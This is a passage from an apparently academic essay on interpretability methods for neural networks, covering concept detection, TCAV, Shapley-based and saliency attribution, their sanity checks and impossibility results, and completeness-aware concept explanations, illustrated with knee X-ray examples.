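Freiesleben describes a set of example images in which basketballs happen to be the only orange objects. "Basketball" and "orange" then apply to the same images, so a classifier could sort every image correctly by responding to either. Anyone who knows the two meanings can distinguish them, and testing the classifier on a picture of an orange traffic cone would show which one it responds to. Finding a separate direction for each would require pairs of images that differ in colour but not in object, and the set contains none. The two are still distinct as generating factors, because someone could paint a basketball grey.

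Another weakness of generating factors is that people may not understand or perceive them. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give the example of an apple, which looks ripe because of biological processes that most people don't understand. People go by its redness, which doesn't make the apple ripe but is easy to see and useful to know. A classifier that recovered the biology would have the true factors but couldn't explain its decision to a shopper, whereas one that used "red" could. Marconato and colleagues also mention colour blindness, where a factor that affects the image makes no difference to what the observer sees.

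This problem is easy to overlook with bone spurs, because a bone spur is both a physical growth that affects the X-ray and a radiology term. "Grade 3" is only a radiology term, with no separate thing in the knee that corresponds to it.

The airplane case comes from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including "hangar" and "airfield". No one had labeled airplanes for the network, but one of its units, number 150, tended to become active where there was an airplane. On a separate collection of images, a simple threshold on this unit distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

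This is good evidence that the unit roughly tracks the extension of "airplane", but weaker evidence about meaning. Räz points out that where we see a plane, the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". He relates this to Quine's argument about the indeterminacy of reference, since the same region of an image usually fits several descriptions. He still credits the network with part of the meaning, because it learned that whatever it detects is evidence for hangars and airfields. A person who has the concept also knows that airplanes fly and carry passengers, which isn't needed to sort scenes.

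### Why examples leave the concept open

Räz examined three methods for finding concepts in trained networks and concluded that none is reliable by itself. Bau and colleagues used network dissection, which matches each unit with the best candidate from a fixed list of concepts. If the concept the network uses isn't on the list, the best match will be wrong. This is a version of van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best available hypothesis may be false if the true one isn't among those available.

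In feature visualization, researchers compute an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. They don't need a list of concepts or examples of them, but someone has to decide what the image shows, and some images show a mixture of things or nothing recognisable. The image also depends on the settings researchers choose to make it look natural.

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, lets users define a concept themselves. They supply examples and random counterexamples, and a program finds the direction in a layer's representation that best separates the two. The examples may still fit more than one concept, as pictures of orange basketballs fit both "orange" and "basketball". The method also detects only concepts whose examples a flat boundary can separate from the counterexamples.

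Räz suggests combining methods, since a concept is more credible when several independent methods detect it. This should help with errors specific to one method, such as a misleading visualization, but less when concepts coincide in the training data. If every orange object in the training images was a basketball, a visualization might well show an orange ball, and TCAV examples from the same source would also fit both "orange" and "basketball". Räz also suggests testing the methods on artificial datasets with labels for intermediate concepts. This is more promising here, because the designer can include grey basketballs to separate the two, but someone would still need a principled way to decide which intermediate concepts to label.

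Räz also argues that studying concepts one at a time may be a mistake. Languages with many colour words divide the whole range of colours differently from languages with few, and the differences aren't limited to the part that a new word covers. If networks with limited capacity behave similarly, the boundary of "bone spur" in a network could depend on which other signs it has to tell apart. Räz offers this only as an analogy, because colours exclude one another and have no hierarchy, which isn't true of most concepts.

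### Freiesleben on human concepts and single units

According to Freiesleben, many people in machine learning believe that networks perform tasks for which people use concepts, that they must therefore have learned the same concepts, and that they store each one in a single unit. He accepts that networks predict well, although theory does not yet guarantee it, and examines the other two claims.

He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He also says that a part of a model represents a concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. In Newton's theory of gravity, for example, the variable *m* represents mass, because increasing it increases the predicted pull.

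The evidence that networks learn human concepts is mixed. Developers routinely reuse parts of a network trained for one task in another, which would not work if the network had learned only quirks of its first dataset. This shows that networks learn general patterns, but those patterns may not match human concepts. TCAV provides more direct evidence. For example, tests with TCAV showed that an image classifier relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines.

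Adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to the input leads to a wrong output, are evidence for the other side. In a well-known case, noise that people cannot see made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. A network that used only human concepts would not make this error. Freiesleben draws on Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that such errors often come from patterns that do predict the class but that people don't use, such as the fine texture typical of sweaters. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that many more useful concepts are non-human than human.

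A researcher can also miss a human concept in a network by testing for the wrong one. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple classifiers applied to the network's representation could predict whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. When they predicted whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. Human players understand both descriptions, but the second fits the network's representation much better.

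Researchers also disagree about whether to call something a concept if no person has it. Räz calls it non-conceptual content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. Boge writes of "functional concept proxies" instead of concepts. A unit of information that no one can describe does not help semantic interpretability, whatever it is called.

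Freiesleben finds the claim about single units much weaker. Pictures from feature visualization can change completely with the starting point of the calculation, and people tend to see familiar things in them. In the earlier dissection studies, even in the best matches he found, a unit's active regions overlapped with the labeled concept by only about 30%, and the researchers counted an overlap of 4% as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing a unit lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average. In other experiments, discouraging units from specializing in particular classes could improve performance.

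Freiesleben infers from the small effect of removing units that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. Bau and colleagues' results, published three years earlier, make this doubtful. They removed the 20 of a layer's 512 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy across all 365 classes barely changed. When they kept only those 20 units in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. A small group of units can therefore carry most of the information for a class even if no single unit is essential.

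This result weakens one of Freiesleben's arguments but not his conclusion, because it involves 20 units rather than a single one. Bau and colleagues also chose the units by their effect on "ski resort", a training label. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, but they did not test whether the network could still recognise snow without the snow unit.

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In a simple regression, nearly every variable stands for something in the world. Duede argues that we have no good reason to believe this of a network's units and weights, and compares networks to highly idealised scientific models that reproduce a pattern without matching its parts. He does not claim to prove that the units and weights have no meaning. Freiesleben lists Räz on the opposite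 side, as someone who finds compelling evidence that single units represent concepts. But Räz says that concepts are also spread across units and layers, and calls their detection unreliable.

Later work mostly supports Freiesleben's view of units. Barez and colleagues report that individual units often respond strongly to seemingly unrelated concepts, and that researchers increasingly turn to directions and curved surfaces in the representation. Some of these meet both his conditions. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write more about the bridge. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features found this way may be illusory or have no effect on the output.

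The radiologist needs the name "bone spur" to fit whatever the grade depends on, and it matters little to her whether the classifier represents bone spurs with one unit or with a direction across 500 units. The difference matters to a developer who labels a single unit "bone spur" and shows her its activity, because that unit may also respond to something else.

### Knowing a concept by name and being able to apply it

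Under Freiesleben's definition, one competent speaker is enough to make a concept human. "Intraepithelial", which means within the layer of cells that covers or lines part of the body, qualifies. Marconato and colleagues point out that the term may be essential in explaining a prediction to a doctor but meaningless to the patient. The decision is the same for both, and the explanation may be true, but the doctor and the patient have different vocabularies. A user's vocabulary is the set of concepts that can be used in an explanation to that user. Barbiero and colleagues, who define interpretability by comparing a model's inference with a user's, also conclude that it is relative to the user.

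Semantic interpretability can still be tested once the user is specified. One can find out whether she understands "intraepithelial" and whether the word correctly describes what the model responded to.

A doctor could also tell the patient what the word means. This would extend her vocabulary in only one respect, because she still couldn't recognise intraepithelial cells under a microscope. Similarly, someone with knee pain may know that a bone spur is a bony growth at a joint without being able to find one on an X-ray. Conversely, a trainee might learn from examples to separate X-rays with spurs from those without before she hears the word "osteophyte". She wouldn't understand an explanation that used the word until someone connected it to the pattern she already recognises.

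The kind of knowledge a user needs depends on what she wants to do with the explanation. A patient who hears that her knee is grade 3 because the joint space has narrowed can understand the reason and ask whether the cartilage will grow back. Unlike a radiologist, she cannot look at the X-ray and object that the space is normal. Plain words therefore help her follow an explanation but do not help her notice that it is false.

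Marconato and colleagues treat a person's own concepts as understandable by definition. That may be true of what the concepts mean, but people can still apply them inconsistently, as radiologists do when they disagree with their own earlier readings of a knee. Marconato and colleagues also note that developers take concept labels from existing collections, which may use a familiar name for something other than what a user means by it. The user can then know the name and apply her own concept correctly, but still misunderstand the model.

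## What feature attribution says and what it leaves open

Feature attribution marks which pixels of an X-ray or which columns of a patient's record mattered to the result, but it usually doesn't name concepts. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the dominant practice in explaining deep learning models and objects that it doesn't clarify how high-level concepts drive a decision. Whether the objection holds depends on what the inputs are.

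### Dividing an output among its inputs

A feature attribution method takes a model and one input, and gives each element of the input a number. In an additive method the numbers are shares of the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write such an explanation as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

where zᵢ is 1 if element i is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φ₀ is the starting value, with every element absent, and φᵢ is the share of element i. With every element present, the sum should equal the model's output or come close to it.

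The best-known rule for setting the shares is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the elements in the set S are present, and n for the number of elements. The share of element i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is a weight: if the elements arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

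Suppose a knee classifier gives "severe" a score of 0.1 when two patches of the X-ray, A and B, are both hidden. It gives 0.5 when only A is visible, 0.3 when only B is visible, and 0.9 when both are. With two patches there are two orders, so each change has a weight of ½:

- Share of A: ½ (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5
- Share of B: ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

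The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. Patch A raises the score by 0.4 alone and by 0.6 when B is visible, so the patches reinforce each other, but the shares don't show this. A classifier with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 would get the same shares, although its patches have independent effects.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The elements' shares must account for the whole output, and an absent element must get nothing. If the model changes so that an element adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. The guarantee applies only once someone has decided what the elements are and what it means for one to be absent.

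An image classifier can't process an image with a hole in it, so any part that is removed has to be replaced with something. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three common choices: a fixed replacement, an average over replacements drawn from other cases, and an average over only those cases that match the elements still present. The last two agree only if the elements are statistically independent, and the choice can affect which elements get credit. Suppose a model uses only patch B, but patches A and B usually look alike. Under the third choice, keeping A alone shifts the expected output, so A gets a share of the credit although the model never uses it.

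### Gradients and local linear models

Computing exact Shapley values takes a number of model runs that doubles with every added element, which is impossible for 50,176 pixels. Gradient-based methods need far less computation. They calculate how fast the output changes as each pixel changes and display the result as a heat map, often called a saliency map. Plain gradients measure this sensitivity, but they don't add up to the output. Integrated Gradients produces values that do, by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the actual image and multiplying each pixel's average by the change in that pixel. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, where each position covers a whole region of the image, so its maps are coarser.

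*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which doesn't look inside the model. For an image, LIME usually divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the model's output for each altered picture. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of patches to these outputs, counts pictures closer to the original more heavily in the fit, and reports each patch's weight. The linear model has the additive form above, but Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values, so its shares may not account for the full output.

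### Several concepts in one place

The main argument against treating an attribution as a reason in domain concepts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attribution assigns numbers to elements of the input, such as pixels, patches or columns.
2. One element, or one group of elements, can carry several concepts at once.
3. Therefore an attribution to those elements does not settle which of the concepts the model used.

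Marconato and colleagues illustrate what feature attribution leaves open with a photograph of a red sports car that a classifier labels "positive". A saliency map highlights the car's pixels. The classifier may have responded to the car, to its being red or to its being sporty, and the map is consistent with all three. Someone who sees only the map can't predict what the classifier will do with a red van or a grey sports car.

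Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found the same ambiguity in real classifiers. In a classifier that estimates age from photographs of faces, the maps for a child, a young adult and a person over 60 all highlighted the eyes. Further analysis suggested that the model had used large irides for the child, and wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest person. In a bird classifier, the maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. For a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the map highlighted the black eye and a red stripe but did not show whether their colour or their shape mattered.

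Suppose patch A in the earlier knee example contains both a bone spur and a marker that a technician placed beside the joint. One classifier responds to the spur and another to the marker, and both produce the four scores given earlier. Shapley values depend only on these scores, so patch A gets a share of 0.5 for both classifiers. If a technician takes the X-ray again without the marker, the first classifier still gives 0.9 but the second gives 0.3. A radiologist who sees patch A highlighted for the second classifier will probably notice the spur, because she knows that spurs matter, and wrongly conclude that the classifier responded to it.

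Smaller patches would separate the spur from the marker if they lie side by side, but they wouldn't help with the sports car, because the same pixels make it red and make it a car. A sharper map can't pick out a property such as colour, texture or shape, because the property has no location of its own.

Another objection is that people can compare many maps, which is a sound way to settle the matter. If patch A keeps its share in knees that have a spur but no marker, the classifier is presumably using the spur. But the person has to know which knees have spurs and which have markers, and choose them for that reason, so the concepts enter through the choice of images. The argument therefore applies to what one can conclude from an attribution alone.

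Feature attribution can still sometimes show a reader that a model had no acceptable reason for its decision, even if the reader doesn't know which concept the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

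### Columns that are already concepts

The second premise often fails for tables. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, note that the columns of a table, unlike raw pixels, are often comprehensible on their own. If a model receives blood pressure as a column, the place and the concept are the same, and a share for the column is a share for blood pressure. Similarly, in Ribeiro and colleagues' first illustration, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. This explanation is both a feature attribution and a concept-level explanation, so a doctor can dispute it in her own terms.

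Readable column names aren't always enough, though. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who decided which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20 using more than 400 columns, which people had designed by hand and described in ordinary language. The social workers saw how much each column contributed to the score. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the columns, not from the model or the type of explanation. One column read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those about food aid to the family, seemed unrelated to the risk.

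Zytek and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere. Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years' experience, saw Shapley-based explanations of predicted complications after heart surgery. They found features that summarised a patient's vital signs over time harder to interpret than the original signals. Security analysts found the raw network logs more useful than the summary statistics the model took as inputs. A feature's name can be written in ordinary English and still not be a term its users know.

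An attribution to a familiar feature can also mislead, because it identifies the concept and the direction of its effect but not why the model uses it. Suppose a thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high for every degree that the room is above 20, and a fever classifier learns to subtract the error. For a patient measured at 38 degrees in a room at 30 degrees, an attribution will correctly report that room temperature counted against fever. A doctor may conclude that the classifier treats a hot room as protective, when it is correcting the thermometer's reading.

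Correlated columns cause a different problem. Suppose height and leg length predict a disease equally well. Two training runs may then produce equally accurate models, one relying more on height and the other more on leg length. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of columns can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning it orders every pair. The proof is four lines long and has been verified with the proof checker Lean. The result is a problem for anyone who takes a ranking as a fact about the disease, but less so for someone who wants to understand one fixed model, because she can give up stability.

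For tabular data, LIME can explain a decision by a range of a feature's values rather than by the feature as a whole. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives the example of a feature whose value lies between 1.5 and 7.8. LIME reports that being in this range is important, while another method would report only that the feature is important. The paper also finds that LIME correctly gives a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, to a feature the model doesn't use. But the ranges usually come from the spread of the data, not from distinctions used in the field. Sokol and Flach contrast "70 g of sugar per 100 g" with "high sugar content", which is closer to how people think about food. Similarly, a joint-space range of 2.1 to 3.4 millimetres may include values on both sides of the point at which a radiologist starts to say "narrow".

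### Choosing the units

In LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated some of this by separating the features a model uses from the "interpretable representation", the list of units the explanation may mention. A text classifier may represent each word as a long list of numbers, while its explanation mentions only the words. The analyst picks the units, and Sokol and Flach conclude that this choice defines the question the explanation answers. Marconato and colleagues also see LIME as a forerunner of explanations in higher-level concepts.

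If an analyst chooses features that can't express the reason for a model's decision, no amount of computation will recover it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every patch of such a photograph is sepia, so no selection of patches can show that the tone is the reason.

But nothing in the mathematics requires patches. Suppose an analyst edits the photograph of the sports car to vary its colour and its body separately, and gets these scores from two classifiers:

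| | Red sports car | Grey sports car | Red van | Grey van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First classifier** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Second classifier** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With a grey van as the starting point, the Shapley formula gives "red" a share of 0 and "sports car" a share of 0.8 in the first classifier, and the reverse in the second. If both scores fall to 0.1 when the car is hidden, the same formula applied to patches instead of concepts gives the car 0.8 in both classifiers.

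To use concepts as units, the analyst must be able to remove one without changing the others. Recolouring a car is feasible, but it isn't obvious how to make a car less sporty without also changing its shape. Even hiding a patch of an image is difficult. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labeled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and hid every patch but one. When they filled each hidden patch with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%, because the fill preserved many of the outlines. When they filled the patches with black, it fell to 9%. The choice of fill could therefore change an analyst's conclusion about how much the hidden patches mattered.

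Feature attribution therefore differs from concept-level explanation in the units that receive a share of the credit, not in whether the method uses gradients, Shapley values or a local linear model. An attribution is a reason in domain concepts if each unit is a concept the user has and the analyst can vary that unit by itself. Methods such as TCAV let users supply a concept through examples, without editing the image.

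The units can also be parts of the network. Achtibat and colleagues trace the output score back through one internal channel at a time, which gives each channel its own map. They also collect the example images in which each channel mattered most. For the Northern Flicker, they named the important channels "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", and acknowledged that the names reflected their subjective understanding of the examples. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the technique to a network that reads DNA sequences, and defines each filter as one concept. This is convenient for computation, but someone still has to find out whether a filter corresponds to anything a biologist would recognise.

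### Maps that barely depend on the model

Everything so far assumes that the attribution correctly describes the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this assumption is false for some popular methods. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. To test this, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting from the layers nearest the output and working back.

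Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative values as it passes the gradient back, produced maps that didn't change, however much of the network was randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image stays visible whatever the gradient is.

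In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. These networks could do no better than guess on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape. An analyst could have mistaken the maps for sensible explanations. They also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp transitions without using any classifier, and found them strikingly similar.

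If a method fails the tests, that is a good reason not to use it to find faults in a model. Passing is only weak evidence in its favour, because even a map of meaningless numbers computed from the weights would change when the weights did. The tests are still used on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of an image classifier called HiT changed greatly when its weights were randomised.

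Doctors had begun to use saliency maps to check AI readings of chest X-rays. Based on a 2022 study, Pranav Rajpurkar reported in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that someone who uses certain attributions to infer how a model behaves may do no better than guessing at random, even when the attributions are computed exactly. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley-based methods and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are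 the sums of theirs. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

For example, suppose a model's only input is joint space width, the reference is a healthy 5 millimetres and the patient's width is 2 millimetres. The model gives a severity score of 0.1 at 5 millimetres and 0.6 at 2. Completeness then fixes the attribution at 0.5, whatever the model does at other widths. As the space narrows from 2 millimetres to 1, the score might keep rising or start to fall. A doctor can't determine which from the attribution. Because of linearity, the same problem arises in models that add up several such terms.

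The 0.5 is still a correct measure of how much the output differs from the reference, but the doctor asked a different question. The theorem shows that nothing in the definition of these methods prevents them from failing, not that they always fail. Linear models are an exception because their slope is the same everywhere. Gradients can still describe very small changes around the patient's own width. The doctor can also enter 1 millimetre into the model and check the output. Bilodeau and colleagues find that repeated queries of this kind can outperform more complicated attribution methods once the task is clearly defined.

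This problem is separate from the one about the sports car, because joint space width is a domain concept and the attribution was still uninformative. Replacing pixels with concepts therefore doesn't avoid the theorem. An analyst who computes Shapley shares for "red" and "sports car" in a neural network faces the same limit if those concepts can vary by degree.

### What attribution is for

Recent defenders of attribution mostly make narrower claims for it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as dividing a single prediction into contributions from features, and distinguish it from interpretability, explanation in general, and cause and effect. An attribution becomes a causal claim only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting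 them, including the reference input and what it means for a feature to be absent.

Sarpong and Commey use this view to explain a finding by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sarpong and Commey argue that "which method is correct?" is usually a badly posed question, because the methods measure different things. This is persuasive for two methods that use different references, but it doesn't defend Guided BackProp, whose maps stayed the same after the model had changed. They also interpret Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but the theorem limits what a reader can infer from a single method and would hold even if all complete and linear methods agreed.

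Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, defend attribution in a more ambitious way, by changing the model. They argue that most models don't contain a set of shares for a later method to discover. Their networks, called PiNets, compute the shares first and then add them up to get the prediction:

output = constant + Σ coefficientᵢ(x) × zᵢ

The user specifies the features zᵢ, and a neural network sets their coefficients separately for each input x. The attribution is itself the final step of the computation, so it can't misrepresent that step. On artificial images of shapes, PiNets matched or exceeded Grad-CAM at highlighting the relevant object. But one version with a poorly suited design classified the images accurately while its highlighting was close to chance, so building the prediction from the attributions did not by itself make them meaningful.

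Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients. A user can see that a feature counted heavily, but not why the network gave it that coefficient. In the image experiments, the zᵢ were the pixels themselves. Such a PiNet would faithfully show that its score for the red sports car came from the car's pixels, but the user still would not know whether the colour mattered.

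## Explaining a decision through named concepts

To test whether the colour of the red sports car affected the classifier's decision, someone has to supply the concept "red". An analyst can look for the concept in the model's representation after the model is trained, but then has to show that the decision depends on it. Alternatively, a developer can build a model that must compute named concepts before it decides. This design makes the decision depend on those concepts, but the developer has to guess beforehand which ones the model will need.

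### Testing a finished model for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, which finds a direction for a user's concept and then measures how the model's output responds along it. An analyst who wants to know whether a knee classifier's "severe" score responds to bone spurs would proceed as follows:

1. Collect X-rays that show bone spurs, and a set of random X-rays. For photographs, 30 pictures from a search engine were sometimes enough to define a concept.
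2. Run both sets through the classifier, record the representation in one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the spurs.
3. For one severe knee, calculate how fast the "severe" score changes as the representation moves a small distance along v. This is the directional derivative, S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's representation.
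4. Do the same for every severe knee. The TCAV score is the share of them for which S is positive.
5. Repeat the procedure with new random X-rays, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. Even a meaningless set of images produces a direction and a score, but its scores should not stay consistently on one side of 0.5.

Suppose the layer has only two numbers, the gradient for one knee is (0.5, −0.2), and v is (0.8, 0.6). Then

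S = 0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.6 = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28

and this knee counts towards the score. A knee with gradient (0.1, −0.5) has S = 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22 and doesn't count. If S is positive for 80 of 100 severe knees, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign matters, so a knee with S = 0.001 counts as much as one with S = 0.28.

On two widely used image classifiers, "striped" came out as important for zebras and "female" as highly relevant to aprons, although neither was a label the networks had learned. In one layer, "dotted" also got a high score for zebras, but it failed the test in step 5.

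Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. The results suggested that all four networks recognised taxis mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, they relied on the picture more as the share of wrong captions rose. The TCAV scores matched both patterns. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for two of the networks correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

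Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also had a high score, and the model did often grade mild cases as 2. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysm less weight. TCAV helped her find the fault but offers no way to correct it.

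The analyst's choice of examples determines what a score measures. In *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, Amara, Samuel and König-Ries took their concepts from an ontology of tomato diseases, which describes bacterial spot by brown colour and spots on the leaf. They then used a program to generate example images, such as pictures in shades of brown. This gives the analyst the field's own terms, but a direction derived from brown pictures may respond as much to soil as to brown lesions.

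### What a high score leaves open

A high TCAV score doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Suppose the first number in the two-number layer tracks a technician's marker and the second tracks bone spurs. If most of the example X-rays with spurs also contain the marker, the fitted direction might again be (0.8, 0.6). If the "severe" score depends only on the marker, with a gradient of (0.5, 0) for every knee, then S is always 0.4 and the TCAV score for bone spurs is 1, although spurs don't affect the classifier's score. Repeating the test with new random X-rays won't reveal the problem, because the fault is in the concept examples.

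Kim and colleagues describe a relative version of TCAV that separates examples of one concept from examples of a related one, instead of from random images. An analyst could use it to compare spurs with markers, but would first have to suspect that the markers mattered.

A list of high scores also does not show that the listed concepts are enough to explain the model's decisions. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) points out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still explain little of what the model does. The paper proposes a completeness score, which measures how much of the model's accuracy remains when only the concepts are available.

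To compute it, they first score each part of an input, such as an image patch, by how far its representation points in each concept's direction, and set low scores to zero. A small network then tries to rebuild the layer's representation from these concept scores, and the rest of the original model classifies the rebuilt version. With the best small network they can train,

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

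If a knee model is right 90% of the time with its original representations and 86% of the time with the rebuilt ones, and guessing is right 50% of the time, completeness is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.9.

An example from Yeh and colleagues shows why one can't judge concepts one at a time. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of *m* independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can still only guess the output, so the completeness of those *m* − 1 concepts is 0. Adding the last one raises it to 1. TCAV may miss these concepts altogether, because each raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. To divide the credit among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley formula with completeness in place of the model's output. With two such concepts, each gets ½.

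Yeh and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a complete set of directions. For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, it found four directions with a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. The phrases closest to one of these directions often contained "worst" and "awful". Adding five such phrases to the end of every test review lowered the average predicted score from 0.516 to 0.103. This is better evidence than the completeness score that the model uses the concept, because they changed the input and measured the effect on the output.

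A program finds such directions without names, so people still have to recognise them. In artificial images where only 5 of 15 shapes mattered, participants identified all five from the program's examples. With four other methods, they identified between 2.75 and 3.9 on average. A high completeness score doesn't ensure that people can recognise the directions, because the small network could probably rebuild most of the representation from enough arbitrary ones. The score therefore means little unless the set is small and people can recognise its members. Yeh and colleagues accept that if a complete set makes no sense to people, the model may rely on concepts that are hard to explain.

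### Concepts that occupy regions

TCAV and the completeness score both assume that a concept is a direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that a classifier need not represent concepts this way, because it is trained to separate classes, not concepts. Their example has four classes, which can be placed at the corners of a square: tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (0, 0), lions at (1, 0) and cows at (0, 1). A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so a linear final layer can tell all four classes apart. But no straight line has the tigers and zebras on one side and the lions and cows on the other, so no single direction separates striped animals from plain ones.

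Crabbé and van der Schaar define a concept as any region where its examples are denser than its counterexamples, even if the region is in several pieces. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's members whose representations fall inside the region. They compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human labels. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. For example, TCAV wrongly associated American crows with yellow wings.

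The comparison is good evidence that regions describe where concepts are, but not that TCAR explains decisions better. TCAR measures how often the members of a class have a concept, which is almost what the human labels record. TCAV is supposed to measure whether more of the concept would raise the score for the class. If a bird classifier represented the wing colour of every crow perfectly but never used it to classify birds, TCAR would still give black wings a high score for crows.

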